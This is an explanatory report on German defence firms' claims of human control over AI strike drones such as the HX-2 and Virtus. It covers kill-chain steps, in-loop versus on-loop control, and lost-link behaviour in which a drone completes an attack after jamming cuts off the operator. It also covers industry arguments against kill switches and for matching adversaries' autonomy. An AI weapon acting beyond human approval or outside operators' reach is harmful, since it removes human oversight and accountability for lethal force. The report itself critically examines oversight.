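# Human-control claims of German defence AI companies

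## The companies, the drones and the meaning of human control

Strike drones are uncrewed aircraft that destroy themselves when they hit a target. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, calls them loitering munitions because they can circle over an area while searching for a target. In February 2026 the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, approved the purchase of two models, the HX-2 from the Munich company Helsing and the Virtus from the Berlin company Stark. Both drones use artificial intelligence to recognise targets and steer towards them. Both manufacturers say that a person stays responsible for the use of force. It is unclear what this commits them to, because an attack involves several decisions and a person can make some of them while software handles the rest.

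The purchase was a change of course for parliament, which had long been wary of armed drones of any kind. Both models had passed live-fire trials by November 2026 but had not yet completed qualification for service, according to *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026). The army wants to start equipping its armoured brigade in Lithuania with the drones in 2027.

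### The companies

Gundbert Scherf, Torsten Reil and Niklas Köhler founded Helsing in Munich in 2021 as a software firm. According to Enders (2025) in *Neue Waffen, neues Geld?*, a study critical of the arms industry, the company first used AI to analyse satellite and other surveillance data, then won a large contract for electronic-warfare technology on the Eurofighter jet. It later moved into drones, which made it well known. Helsing now has about 900 staff, according to The Next Web's *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation* (2026). The July 2026 funding round reported there made it Europe's most valuable defence start-up.

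Helsing's ownership is a sensitive point because the company offers European governments independence from American suppliers. Helsing (2026) describes itself as "predominantly European-owned" but gives no percentage. Reil put the European share at about 80 percent in May, but the round then grew by half a billion dollars, and its investors include JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs and Canada's public pension fund.

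Quantum Systems, an older company also from the Munich area, mainly makes reconnaissance drones that take off vertically and carry cameras rather than warheads. Florian Seibel, a former Bundeswehr helicopter pilot, founded it in 2015. By the company's own count, repeated in The Next Web's *Quantum Systems raises $1.2bn and doubles its valuation to $8bn* (2026), its drones flew more than 19,000 missions in Ukraine in 2025. Blackstone, Noteus, Airbus and Advent led the $1.2bn funding round. Großwald's *Quantum Systems Raises USD 1.2 Billion at an USD 8 Billion Valuation* (2026) puts the workforce at about 1,600.

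Some of Quantum Systems' earlier investors had rules against weapons, which kept the company out of strike drones, so Seibel co-founded Stark as a separate company in 2024. The separation may not last. Großwald reports that Seibel used the 2026 funding round to "clean up" the shareholder register and clear the way to armed drones. By October, Quantum Systems was considering a move into strike weapons, the defence news site hartpunkt reports in *Quantum Systems prüft Engagement in den Bereichen Strike und Space* (2026). Seibel has not ruled out a merger with Stark, though a Stark spokesperson said there were no plans for one.

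Stark raised €500 million in June 2026. Ruitenberg (2026), in *Helsing raises $1.8 billion in Europe's biggest defense-startup round*, puts its value at €3.2 billion, while The Next Web's *Stark Defence raises €500M led by Sequoia and Founders Fund* puts it above €3.5 billion. The founders and employees hold the majority, and about 50 investors share the rest, including the American billionaire Peter Thiel. Bundestag members asked about his stake before the drone vote, and the defence ministry told them that Thiel Capital held less than 10 percent. The holding has since shrunk. Stark's chief executive, Uwe Horstmann, is a venture capitalist and a reserve officer. The company works in five countries and has more than 20,000 square metres of production space, according to one of its backers, the NATO Innovation Fund (2026).

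Rheinmetall is an older kind of arms company, founded in 1889 and publicly traded. It employs tens of thousands of people and makes guns, ammunition and armoured vehicles. It is Germany's largest defence contractor, but it missed the first strike drone award because its own drone programme had fallen behind schedule. Enders describes a rivalry between such established groups and the start-ups, in which Helsing let a deal with Rheinmetall collapse, reportedly because Helsing did not want to be a mere supplier. Ruitenberg nevertheless lists Rheinmetall among the manufacturers that use Helsing's AI.

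### The drones and the software

Helsing built the HF-1, its earlier and simpler strike drone, with Ukrainian industry for use in Ukraine. Ukraine also has its successor, the HX-2, which the Bundeswehr is buying. The HX-2 is meant to destroy vehicles and guns well beyond the reach of the soldiers who launch it. A photograph from the German trials shows an HX-2 just before it hits a tank.

Stark's Virtus does the same job. It carries a 5 kg warhead, and Forces News' *X marks the spot as Ukrainians keep Russian armour at a distance* describes it as a weapon against armour far beyond the range of shoulder-fired missiles. The operator plots a route and enters what the drone should look for. Stark (2026) gives a range of over 130 km and a flight time of up to 90 minutes. Because the Virtus can also land vertically, troops can fly it repeatedly in training.

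Altra, by contrast, is software for running battlefield operations. Helsing's systems merge data from drones, radar, satellites and cameras into one live picture, and Enders notes that the company advertises Altra as a way to steer swarms of drones. Altra sits between the sensor that detects a target and the weapon that hits it. Much of the argument about human control concerns this stage, although the drone gets most of the attention.

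AI became valuable in these weapons largely because of jamming. The cheap attack drones of the early war in Ukraine needed a pilot to watch through the drone's camera and steer it by radio all the way to impact. When Russian and Ukrainian forces learned to jam the signal, many of those drones became useless. A drone with image-recognition software on board can complete its attack without the radio. This gives it a military advantage but makes human control harder, because the operator needs the same radio link to call off an attack.

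### One attack, step by step

Soldiers call the sequence of an attack the kill chain. Its six steps are find, fix, track, select, strike and assess. American doctrine calls the fourth and fifth "target" and "engage". One example of a target is a howitzer under netting at the edge of a wood, some way behind the front.

A reconnaissance drone's camera picks up a long straight shape among the trees. The first step, finding, happens when either an analyst notices the shape on a screen or automatic target recognition, software that detects and classifies possible targets in images, draws a box round it. To fix the target, someone or something must then establish its exact position and what it is. It might be a howitzer, a wooden decoy or a farmer's trailer, and even a howitzer might belong to one's own side. Tracking the target means keeping it in view, which matters because gun crews drive off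 after firing.

Selection requires the most judgement. Someone has to decide whether this gun, and not the radar two kilometres away, is worth a drone now, whether the law allows the attack, and whether it would put the people in the nearby farmhouse at undue risk. A crew then launches the strike drone, which flies to the wood and looks for the gun with its own camera. In the last part of the flight, terminal guidance software keeps the drone on the chosen target. Afterwards the reconnaissance drone, still overhead, shows whether the howitzer is burning or needs a second attack.

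Ukrainian forces have fought in roughly this way. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Unleashes German Cutting-Edge Virtus Drone, Hitting Russian Target in Debut Strike* describes a video from Zaporizhzhia in which a Vector reconnaissance drone from Quantum Systems supported the Virtus in its first reported combat strike.

### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

Discussions of who controls such an attack mostly use three phrases. With a *human in the loop*, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a *human on the loop*, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under *full autonomy*, the weapon, once activated, chooses and attacks targets without anyone approving the attack or standing by to intervene.

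Each of these terms covers a range of quite different arrangements. Suppose an officer studies the reconnaissance video, picks out the howitzer, approves the attack and has the strike drone launched. The drone then flies for half an hour, searches the edge of the wood and locks on to whatever its software matches to a howitzer. Suppose instead that software found the gun and proposed it, and that the officer first saw it through the strike drone's camera, a few seconds before pressing a key. Both attacks had a human in the loop. In the first, the officer selected the target but did not control the final identification. In the second, the officer controlled the last moment but relied on the software to find and locate the gun. The difference matters in practice with a drone that can stay up for 90 minutes, because in that time the howitzer may leave and an ambulance may park where it stood.

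With a human on the loop, control depends on whether the person can really stop the attack. That depends on how many seconds they have, what the screen shows and how many other drones they are watching. Stark's control software, Minerva, lets one operator manage several drones at once. The person also needs a working radio link. When jamming or distance cuts the connection, which engineers call a lost link, no order to abort can arrive. If the drone then breaks off, the person has kept some control through the design. If it keeps searching for a target, a weapon that had a human on the loop at launch is operating with full autonomy. Enders raises the same problem for the stricter phrase, "human in the loop", asking how anyone should picture that once the pilot has no radio contact.

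Even when a weapon is fully autonomous, a commander still chooses the area, the time and the kind of target, perhaps only howitzers inside a box five kilometres across. This is why experts can disagree about whether the same weapon is autonomous. In *Verantwortungsvoller Umgang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, Grübel and Müller discuss the Switchblade, an American strike drone. They write that a person sets the area and the target beforehand, follows the attack on a display and can step in, and that the drone can attack only targets entered in advance. They count this in favour of sufficient human control, but concede that many people class the drone as autonomous because it identifies and attacks the target by itself.

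Part of the dispute is over the word *autonomous*. According to Grübel and Müller, the German defence ministry calls a weapon *automated* if it carries out if-then instructions that a person has programmed, and *autonomous* only if it can perceive its surroundings, judge, decide, act and learn without human influence. Under this definition, a drone could hunt for howitzers unsupervised and still not count as autonomous, because it does not learn or set its own aims.

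Press descriptions of the German products are no more definite about human control. Höller writes that loitering munitions search until a human operator decides whether to authorise a strike. The Next Web, in an article about Stark, says they identify threats autonomously and destroy them. Forces News reports that the Virtus operator orders or aborts the attack. According to Militarnyi's *German Company Stark Defence Presented Virtus Attack Drone, Already Operating at Front* (2025), the operator "has the option of manual confirmation before impact", which implies that confirmation is not required.

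The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a research group, offers a more useful test in its definition of human control, which Grübel and Müller adopt. A weapon is under human control when a person understands the situation well enough and, at the same time, has the means to intervene. An operator with a working abort button but a frozen picture does not understand the situation well enough. The officer who studied the howitzer closely and then lost the link understood the situation but can no longer intervene. The test still does not specify how much understanding or ability to intervene is enough, but it focuses on particular people at particular steps.

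### Innere Führung

The debate in Germany also involves the Bundeswehr's own doctrine about what a soldier may leave to others. *Innere Führung*, roughly "inner leadership", binds soldiers to the constitution, the law and their own conscience. It was a response to the Nazi period, when soldiers of the Wehrmacht, the regime's armed forces, swore unconditional obedience to Hitler in person. After the war, many of those accused of crimes pleaded that they had followed orders. When West Germany prepared to rearm in the early 1950s, a group of reformers around the former officer Wolf Graf von Baudissin wanted an army that would not accept that plea. Their ideal was the *citizen in uniform*, a soldier who keeps a citizen's rights, duties and moral judgement.

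The Soldiers' Act of 1956 turned much of this into law. Soldiers must obey orders, but they may refuse an order that violates human dignity, and they must refuse one if carrying it out would be a crime. Superiors may give only orders that respect international law, and they are responsible for the orders they give. Soldiers who obey a criminal order are guilty only if they recognised the crime, or if it was obvious from the circumstances they knew.

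Freedom of conscience can protect a soldier who refuses an order even when obeying it would not be a crime. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to continue work on a Bundeswehr software project because he feared it would support the war in Iraq. Two years later the Federal Administrative Court found that the constitution's guarantee of freedom of conscience protected his refusal.

All of this assumes that a human makes the decision. A targeting program cannot refuse an order, recognise a crime or stand trial. If the howitzer turns out to be a farmer's trailer, responsibility under this tradition depends on what the person who gave the order and the person who carried it out each knew. A soldier who sees a strike drone's target only as a box on a screen labelled "howitzer" knows few of the circumstances, and under the rule on guilt may be blameless for that reason. Keeping a person in the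 loop therefore does not help much if that person sees too little to be held responsible.

Grübel, who wrote as a Christian Democratic member of the Bundestag, and Müller consider AI-supported weapons compatible with Innere Führung as long as people keep responsibility and control. They favour the technology and think that politicians who delay it for too long may be failing the troops. But they recognise that soldiers must trust their own judgement enough to overrule the machine, while knowing that people also make mistakes. They want the Bundeswehr to train soldiers for this, and suggest its ethics classes, taught mostly by military chaplains, as one place to do it.

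A manufacturer can only partly ensure human control. Helsing or Stark can build a drone that will not dive until someone presses a key, and can design the screen so that the person pressing it sees the farmhouse as well as the gun. The armed force that buys the drone decides the rest: whether operators must use an optional confirmation, how many drones each operator handles, how large an area the drone may search, and what it should do, within the limits of its software, when it loses contact with the operator. Ukraine and Germany can fly the same model under different orders. A company's statement about human control is therefore at most a promise about the drone's design, and the question is how much of that promise the design secures and how much depends on the soldiers who use it.

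## What the companies say about human control

Much of the short ethics statement on Helsing's website is about customers. The company puts "particular emphasis on determining the democracies we work with" and uses numerical and other guidelines to judge possible customer countries. According to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, Helsing began with the Economist's Democracy Index, a ranking of countries, but the index did not cover grey areas such as the moral standards a country keeps to in a conflict. Contrary Research adds that staff now discuss such cases in company-wide ethics workshops, although the founders make the final decision.

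This policy limits who can buy the drones, but a democratic buyer can still use them with very little human control. Helsing calls the idea of a human in the loop "well established", but acknowledges that how effectively a person scrutinises AI depends strongly on cognitive load, fatigue, the perceived reliability of the AI and the design of the interface. A drone can therefore have a human in the loop and still get little scrutiny, for instance when a tired operator has watched the software identify forty targets correctly and approves the forty-first without checking it. Helsing says that it works on such problems daily, but its statement contains no limits, such as a maximum number of drones per operator or a minimum time for looking at an image.

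Helsing ties human control partly to operator training. At Enforce Tac 2026, a security trade fair in Nuremberg, the company showed a simulator for HX-2 operators. *Helsing's HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* (Barone, 2026) reports that staff at the stand stressed human-in-the-loop control and the need for operators who know the weaknesses of AI as well as its strengths. The simulator can reproduce jamming and bad weather, and operators can switch between highly assisted and more manual control.

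Some of the publicity undermines this training. *Combat AI from Europe*, a report by the Ukrainian state news agency Ukrinform on a visit to Helsing, credits the HX-2 with finding the same target again with 99.9 percent accuracy but describes no test conditions. An operator who believes that figure has less reason to check the screen carefully.

Helsing also says in its ethics statement that democracies need technology that is "understandable, transparent and auditable". If a drone hit a farmer's trailer, an audit could establish what the software proposed, what the operator saw and when they agreed. Helsing does not say who would carry out such an audit or what records the drone keeps.

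### What Helsing promises for the HX-2

When Helsing unveiled the HX-2 on 2 December 2024, its co-founder Gundbert Scherf said that the drone offered autonomy "while retaining full human control and oversight". In the same press release, Helsing (2024) promised "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance". These two promises conflict once jamming cuts the link. Janes, a defence publisher, concluded from the company's information that an HX-2 without a link could still search for, identify and engage targets, which would mean that it resists jamming by operating without human control.

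Journalists asked Helsing about this problem on 10 July 2025, at the company's first media day in Munich. Simon Brünjes, a vice president responsible for sales, answered most of the questions about drones, and the published accounts of his answers differ.

The broadest version of the claim comes from the hartpunkt reporter Waldemar Geiger, in an article also published by Calibre Defence as *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*. Without quoting the company, Geiger writes that Helsing could hand the attack decision to the AI but leaves it to humans for ethical reasons. Geiger adds that this matches both Helsing's commitment and the demand of Western armed forces for a human in the loop. Because the two currently agree, it is unclear what Helsing would do if a large customer asked for something else.

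Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025) describes the discussion as heated. Brünjes said that a human has to approve each attack and that Helsing had decided on moral grounds not to support full autonomy. He said he had seen targets near the front that were close to kindergartens and civilian traffic, and in such places he wanted "a human being making the decision and not the machine". But he said, in the reporter's paraphrase, that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be a different question, because a country that kept to such scruples might lose if the other side ignored them.

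Ukrinform's correspondent asked whether an HX-2 that had lost its signal could find and strike a target by itself. "Technically, yes," Brünjes replied, but Helsing was "not implementing that feature for Ukrainian forces at this time". He said this was because the drones were operating on Ukrainian territory.

Withholding a feature from one customer for the time being is a much smaller commitment than ruling out full autonomy for everyone. The narrower version is a direct quotation, so it is the safer guide to what Helsing has committed itself to. The reason about territory would also apply to German soldiers defending Lithuania, but so would the exception Brünjes made for a full-scale war with Russia, which is the war the Bundeswehr is buying the drone for.

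The accounts are consistent about what happens when the link is lost. An HX-2 that loses contact before anyone has approved an attack flies back to the last point where it had a connection, and the operator decides again. Ukrinform adds that once the operator has authorised a strike on an identified target, the drone can complete it even if jamming cuts the connection on the final approach. By this account, Janes was right about the final approach but wrong about the search. "Full human control" lasts until approval, after which jamming can leave the operator unable to stop the attack.

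In another Janes report, Brünjes listed automatic target recognition among the drone's capabilities but said that Ukraine would not use it, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens. This detail is missing from the other accounts. Apparently, either Helsing or its customer did not trust the software near civilians.

Scherf made the most sweeping statement shortly before the Bundestag approved the German purchase in February 2026. osna.fm's *Kamikaze Drone Maker Helsing Calls for Europe to Arm NATO's Eastern Flank* quotes him as saying, "We do not build autonomous killer machines." osna.fm has published his next sentence in English both as "No machine makes a decision for itself" and as "No machine makes a decision on our behalf". Scherf said AI only automates reconnaissance, so soldiers no longer have to go through images one by one and have more time for human decisions.

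Taken literally, neither version is accurate. An HX-2 searching a wood for a reported howitzer has to decide which of the shapes below it matches the description. Helsing has also tested software with much more freedom. In 2025 it flew an AI agent called Centaur on a Saab Gripen E fighter. Ukrinform reports that after the pilot switched it on, Centaur made all decisions about manoeuvres and target engagement. This was a trial against a human-piloted aircraft, not a real attack. Scherf's sentence makes sense only if "decision" means the final approval to use force.

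### In the loop or on the loop

Reports on Helsing sometimes put the operator in the loop and sometimes on the loop. This ambiguity comes partly from the company, which Prus quotes in *Helsing involved in British Army's ASGARD project to improve targeting* as saying, "A human operator stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions." Helsing supplies the HX-2 drone and its Altra software for ASGARD, a British Army project to find and strike targets faster. Meta-Defense (2025), a French defence site, also uses both terms and attributes them to public documentation on the drone.

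The word "or" matters because a distracted operator who does nothing prevents an attack when in the loop but allows it when on the loop. Helsing does not define "critical decisions", so it is unclear whether the phrase includes the drone's choice between two similar vehicles.

When only one of the two phrases appears, a reporter has usually chosen it. Navy Leaders' *Helsing Launches HX-2 Strike Drone From Littoral Boat For First Time* (2026) describes the operator as "in the loop for all strike decisions", but the sentence is not a quotation from the company. Barone's account of the Nuremberg stand is also a paraphrase.

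Helsing co-founder Niklas Köhler gave the clearest description of the procedure in a briefing, which hartpunkt reported and UAS Vision also published as *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*. A reconnaissance system identifies a target and sends the HX-2 its coordinates and a short description, such as "main battle tank in position". The operator gives the launch command. The drone flies to the area and finds the reported target by itself. The operator then confirms that this is the right target, and the drone attacks without further help.

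The article calls this arrangement "on the loop". Under the usual definitions it is a human in the loop, because the drone cannot attack until the operator has confirmed the target. The label may refer to the flight and the search, which the operator only watches. It may also allow for a version of the HX-2 that needs no confirmation. Helsing's public wording fits both readings, and the dated statements show no steady shift from one phrase to the other. A specification would settle the question if it stated that the software cannot start the final attack without the operator's confirmation.

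### Stark, Quantum Systems and Rheinmetall

Stark's statements are less detailed. The phrase "option of manual confirmation before impact" is a paraphrase of what a company representative told Militarnyi at a trade exhibition in September 2025. "Option" could mean, for example, that the customer can switch the confirmation on or off for all its drones, or that each operator can choose for each attack. The representative also said that the Virtus can turn back if necessary.

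Stark's account of its swarm trials with the Bundeswehr emphasises speed. The trials combined reconnaissance drones, software and strike drones to "significantly reduce the time between detection and engagement", and Stark wants the Bundeswehr to have a usable capability by 2027. Brünjes had told reporters in Munich that human approval means lengthening the interval between target and decision. The two aims are compatible if the time is saved by passing on coordinates faster. But the time between detection and engagement also includes the operator's thinking time, and the British Army's chief, Roly Walker, has praised ASGARD because it "exponentially reduces the time to see, decide, and strike".

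Quantum Systems made its most explicit statement in Britain. Vito Tomasi, who runs its British subsidiary, argued in an article for Business Reporter that autonomous systems must support human judgement under pressure and must not remove human oversight. The accompanying press release, EIN Presswire's *For the best outcomes, both autonomous machines and humans should do what* (2026), says that "meaningful human control remains essential", partly for ethical reasons. This commitment limits the company little while it mainly sells camera drones, but will limit it more if it moves into strike weapons.

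The company's products can already form part of an attack. Calibre Defence describes footage from Zaporizhzhia in which the company's Vector found a howitzer and Stark's Virtus then attacked it. Neither manufacturer's assurance about its own drone would therefore cover the whole attack.

Armin Papperger, the chief executive of Rheinmetall, has gone furthest in asking for outside rules. In June 2026, at the Eurosatory arms fair near Paris, he told the German news agency dpa that the world needed limits like those for nuclear weapons, so that people, not AI, would keep deciding when to fire. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Rüstungsbranche* quotes him as saying that no company or individual can set such limits, and that an ethics council or a UN resolution would have to. The headline writers called this a ban on the use of weapons by AI, but in the quotations Papperger speaks of rules and limits and does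 not say exactly what they would forbid.

Rheinmetall builds drones, vehicles and ships that can steer themselves, but according to trend's *Rheinmetall-Chef ist für Verbot von KI-Waffeneinsatz* (2026), Papperger also said that a human takes the final decision in every one of its systems, which he called the company's ethical approach. He conceded that leaving the decision to AI was already technically possible, and that things would become difficult if an enemy army did so. Brünjes had raised the same worry a year earlier. Papperger concluded that worldwide rules were necessary, whereas Brünjes, as reported, concluded that Western armies might have to match their opponents.

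### Five claims to test

"Full human control" is too vague to test. Breaking the companies' statements down into five questions about a particular attack makes them easier to check.

| Question | Helsing | Stark | Quantum Systems | Rheinmetall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target? | Partly addressed: the drone receives a target report, then finds the target itself | Partly addressed: software recognises targets | Not addressed | Not addressed |
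| Who approves the attack? | The operator confirms the target | Unclear: manual confirmation is an "option" | Only in general terms: human control "remains essential" | A human takes the final decision |
| Can someone cancel it? | Not addressed for the time after approval | Partly addressed: the drone can turn back | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| What happens on lost link? | Before approval the drone turns back; after approval it can complete the attack | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
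| Who answers for errors? | Not addressed | Not addressed | Only in general terms | Not addressed |

The companies are most definite about approval, which is what "human in the loop" describes, and say much less about target selection. According to Köhler, the HX-2 receives a finished target report, and it does not matter which reconnaissance system produced it. That system may have relied heavily on software. Helsing's Altra, according to Barone, recognises targets automatically and recommends engagements. An operator may confirm that the drone has found the reported tank without asking whether anyone should attack that tank.

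Cancellation matters most in the last moments, after the operator has approved the attack. Köhler says that the final three seconds decide whether the drone hits, because it dives fast and has to correct for the wind and the target's movement. He does not say whether the operator can still cancel the attack at that point. He also describes a future HX-2 that loses sight of a vehicle behind a smoke screen, waits for the smoke to clear and attacks again. By then other people may have arrived. It is unclear from Helsing's present account whether the operator would have to give approval again.

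Some people in the industry regard a guaranteed way to cancel as a weakness. An interviewer in *We Must Not Tie Our Own Hands* cites the chief executive of Arx Robotics, a German maker of military robots, as saying that mandatory kill switches had made drones vulnerable in Ukraine. The interviewee, an AI consultant and professor, agreed, arguing that a kill switch makes a system useless if the enemy can exploit it. This is a serious objection to a badly protected switch, but it does not apply in the same way to an abort command that only the drone's operator can send, or to a drone that turns back by itself when it loses contact.

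The companies say almost nothing about errors. Their general assurance that a person stays responsible could refer to the operator who confirmed the target, the commander who set the search area or the engineers who trained the software. None of the companies says what it would accept as its own fault.

### The best case for the companies, and the critics' reply

Helsing's best argument for building such weapons is that whoever makes them sets their limits. The company writes that open societies that care about ethics "cannot leave the development of advanced defence technologies to third parties". The reasoning is that AI weapons will exist whatever Germany does, and that in practice the manufacturer's software determines whether a drone with no radio contact turns back or keeps searching for targets. A country that buys from abroad may have to accept the supplier's choice, while one with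 its own industry can ask for a different rule, inspect the software and change it. Scherf made the political version of this argument at the media day, saying that restraint without the ability to act was "nothing more than weakness".

The lost-link rule supports the argument to some extent. When the drone turns back under jamming, the customer loses a strike, and jamming resistance is one of the HX-2's main selling points, so Helsing gives up something by restricting that capability. However, the argument is not evidence that a European company will keep its promises, and it depends on the customer using its power to inspect the software.

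Christoph Marischka of the IMI, an anti-militarist research group in Tübingen, thinks, by contrast, that the arms industry now sets policy. His main example is the "drone wall". In March 2025, just after parliament had lifted the debt limit for military spending, Scherf proposed placing tens of thousands of combat drones along NATO's eastern flank. Less than two weeks later, the defence ministry announced that it would soon sign contracts for strike drones. The sequence shows how closely the company's public arguments and its sales were connected, though it does not prove that Scherf's proposal caused the decision.

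Ethical language can help with those sales. Marischka recalls that in 2022 Florian Seibel of Quantum Systems described the arms industry as old white men in grey suits and said that his company had different values. Less than a year later, Seibel was advertising "combat-proven" capabilities to other customers. Ethics also helps with hiring. Helsing reports that the subject comes up in nearly every job interview, and Scherf says that many employees come from outside the defence industry and want to stand behind their products morally. A promise that attracts staff and reassures politicians may still be sincere, but a slogan about killer machines is easy to adopt and deserves less weight than a rule that makes the drone break off an attack.

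Scherf's description of the drone wall is also hard to reconcile with the promise. Marischka quotes a report in which Scherf called it an intelligent barrier that would fight enemy forces, let friendly troops through and possibly replace minefields. Mines explode without anyone's approval. If an operator has to confirm every target, the wall needs enough operators for the worst hour of an invasion. Helsing told journalists in Munich that the German army alone might use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day in a full-scale war. Spread evenly, that is about 83 an hour across the whole army, which people could probably approve one at a time. But an armoured attack would concentrate many of them in a few places over a few minutes, when operators would be under the most pressure to skip confirmation.

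Marischka's other objection concerns software updates. Citing Bloomberg, he writes that Helsing updates its drones about once a week, and he expects that nobody will be able to trace whether an update has shifted the balance between human control and autonomy. Frequent updates make military sense, since Brünjes says that conditions at the front change about every two weeks. But the objection is strong, because Brünjes has confirmed that the HX-2 could technically attack without a link. Helsing chose the present restriction and could drop it in a later version. Whether outsiders would notice depends on their access to the software and its change records, so "auditable" would have to mean that they have this access.

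### What the German public asks for

The companies' promises address a strong public demand. *Die Einschläge kommen näher* (Masuhr and Schaal, 2026) reports on a survey by two Hamburg institutions, the Bundeswehr's university and the defence think tank GIDS. The pollster Civey surveyed a nationwide online sample of 2,500 adults between August and December 2025, using quotas and weighting to match the population. The margin of error is 2.5 percentage points. These figures exclude a separate sample of people from Hamburg and its surroundings.

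Of those questioned, 87 percent wanted humans to keep control over military AI, and 73 percent wanted to be able to trace how an AI system had reached a decision. Slightly more than half thought it important for Germany to have its own military AI systems, and only about a quarter wanted to ban AI in weapons altogether. Seventy-six percent agreed that protecting German soldiers' lives should take priority over concerns about autonomous systems, and only 4 percent disagreed.

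Many people must therefore have agreed both that humans should keep control and that soldiers' lives matter more than concerns about autonomy. Masuhr and Schaal see this as the central political problem, because robots may need more autonomy to replace soldiers effectively at the front. Respondents were more critical when asked about autonomous weapons such as drones, with 41 percent against and 27 percent in favour. When the question explicitly mentioned autonomous decisions to kill, opposition rose by about ten points and support fell by about as much.

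It is hard to tell from the 87 percent figure which kind of control people want. Masuhr and Schaal point out that respondents may have understood "human control" in different ways, and that the survey did not ask them to accept any drawback in return for it. They also cite a POLITICO poll from February 2026 that named a drawback for each option: less transparency for AI and slower decisions for humans. In that poll, 47 percent of Germans preferred human decisions and 33 percent were favourable to AI systems. The two surveys used different questions, so the gap between 87 and 47 percent does not measure how many people would give up human control for speed, but it does suggest that support is weaker when human control is presented with a drawback.

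A third survey, which the German technical inspection association TÜV commissioned in October 2025, comes closest to the question of who answers for errors. Of those surveyed, 81 percent wanted clear final responsibility to lie with a human, while 41 percent found partly autonomous systems acceptable. The human in the loop that the companies promise meets the first wish only if that person can be identified and had a real choice. Masuhr and Schaal likewise consider the moment of decision too narrow a focus. They want responsibility to cover planning, procurement, design and training as well, and they call on the Bundeswehr to explain publicly how human judgement and control will work within its chain of command.

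## How firms and engineers appeal to Innere Führung

An explanation of human judgement in the Bundeswehr's chain of command would have to start from Innere Führung, the doctrine that ties a soldier's obedience to law and conscience. Several founders and heads of German defence start-ups, such as Seibel and Horstmann, know it from their own service. The founder of Arx Robotics is also a former army officer, according to Unternehmertag's *Marc Wietfeld*. But their companies do not seem to use the doctrine in their advertising. Web searches for its name together with Helsing, Stark or Arx Robotics found no company applying it to its products, and Helsing's ethics statement refers to democracy instead. It is unclear whether Quantum Systems has used the term. One likely reason firms avoid it is that Innere Führung is specific to the Bundeswehr, while a company such as Helsing also supplies Ukraine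 and Britain, where an appeal to democracy is easier to understand.

The ethicist Benedikt Bussmann joined Rheinmetall from university research in October 2026. Jungbauer (2026) asked him in *KI im Krieg* whether he was a fig leaf, and Bussmann replied that he would object if the company suddenly claimed to build "ethical weapon systems". He thinks nothing within a war can civilise it, so restraint has to come from outside, through politics and diplomacy. He does support "ethics by design", which means considering transparency and accountability while a system is being developed.

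The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a political foundation close to the Christian Democrats, published a volume on Innere Führung and AI. In its chapter on industrial policy, Rohleder and Ursuleac write that success in the contest between political systems requires digital technology and respect for the values that Innere Führung stands for. This is a general hope that does not commit any manufacturer to anything.

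### The GhostPlay studies

The clearest appeal to Innere Führung comes from Yvonne Hofstetter, founder and a managing director of the company 21strategies. She also works on GhostPlay, a project that develops AI for fast decisions in high-intensity combat and is funded by dtec.bw, the Bundeswehr's centre for digital and technology research. *Wie KI Innere Führung lernt* ("How AI learns Innere Führung"; Hofstetter 2022) sets out a method for building the doctrine's values into software. An English version, *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (Hofstetter and Verbovszky 2023), followed. Both were published by a research group at the Bundeswehr's university in Hamburg that is part of GhostPlay. Hofstetter has a stake in what she recommends, because she is GhostPlay's "value lead", a new kind of job that the method creates.

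The studies draw on interviews with ten officers in 2022, whom Hofstetter does not present as representative. The guiding question was how they could help produce a "morally good Smart Comrade" that would fit Innere Führung, that the Bundeswehr would use willingly, and that would bring technology leadership. This wording left the officers little room to answer that AI and the doctrine may not fit together.

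The officers' values varied widely. Hofstetter notes that ten to twelve interviewees are often enough for the same terms to recur in interviews of this kind, but here they did not. One general expected some people to define ethics as "when we win and the others lose". All ten supported the use of AI and agreed that only the military leader who uses it is responsible for it. One ruled out blaming a developer who had programmed the system five years earlier.

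The officers were willing to take responsibility on certain conditions. They wanted quality standards and realistic training with the system, and one of them wanted the standards to include a permitted error rate for each scenario. They also wanted to decide for themselves whether to use the AI at all.

Hofstetter and Verbovszky focus on what they call tactical AI, software that chooses and carries out moves in battle as well as sorting information. One officer said the Bundeswehr would win by working at machine speed, which meant taking the human out, and that this idea always caused "great horror". Hofstetter and Verbovszky write that in future "the AI is the commander". Building Innere Führung into such a system therefore requires much more than adding an approval button to a drone.

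### From human dignity to a button

The method follows IEEE 7000, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in September 2021. Hofstetter and Verbovszky write that the standard was meant partly to restrain digital businesses that neglect law and ethics, and that the vote on whether it should also apply to defence systems was very close. It covers one system in one setting, so a certificate can apply to a product but not to a whole company. Helsing issues frequent updates, so a certificate for the HX-2 could soon describe an older version.

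The study's example is the Smart Gepard, an imagined robot version of the Gepard, a retired anti-aircraft tank with a crew of three. Developers begin by deciding what belongs to the system and where it will operate. If the Smart Gepard takes its target data from a network instead of its own sensors, they have to examine whoever supplies it. A demonstrator mainly concerns auditors, parliament and procurement officials, while a Smart Gepard fighting in Ukraine also concerns soldiers, civilians and the opposing government.

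These groups are the stakeholders, and the value lead guides them through three ethical theories. They use utilitarianism to consider the consequences of using the machine, duty ethics to consider the rules that hold whatever the consequences, and virtue ethics to consider how working with the machine affects people's character. The study's most searching questions come from virtue ethics, for instance whether a Smart Gepard would make its operators careless or make killing seem trivial.

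Suppose a stakeholder demands that the tank never act on its own calculations without authorisation. The value lead assigns this demand to a core value, human dignity, and records human authorisation of fire as a "value quality", a form that dignity takes in this system. Tables link each stakeholder's statement to a value, so that developers can trace a software function back to the demand behind it. The stakeholders approve the tables, then rank the groups of values. In ranking them, they must also consider current and planned laws and the manufacturer's mission and economic interests.

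"Human authorisation of fire" is still too vague to program. The next step turns it into "ethical value requirements", which can concern the technology or the organisation and must be testable. For the Smart Gepard, Hofstetter and Verbovszky suggest three:

- The display gives the probability that the target is a legitimate adversary, for example 98.9 percent.
- A countdown gives the number of seconds for which firing would still be useful.
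- The operator hands the engagement over to the AI by pressing a button.

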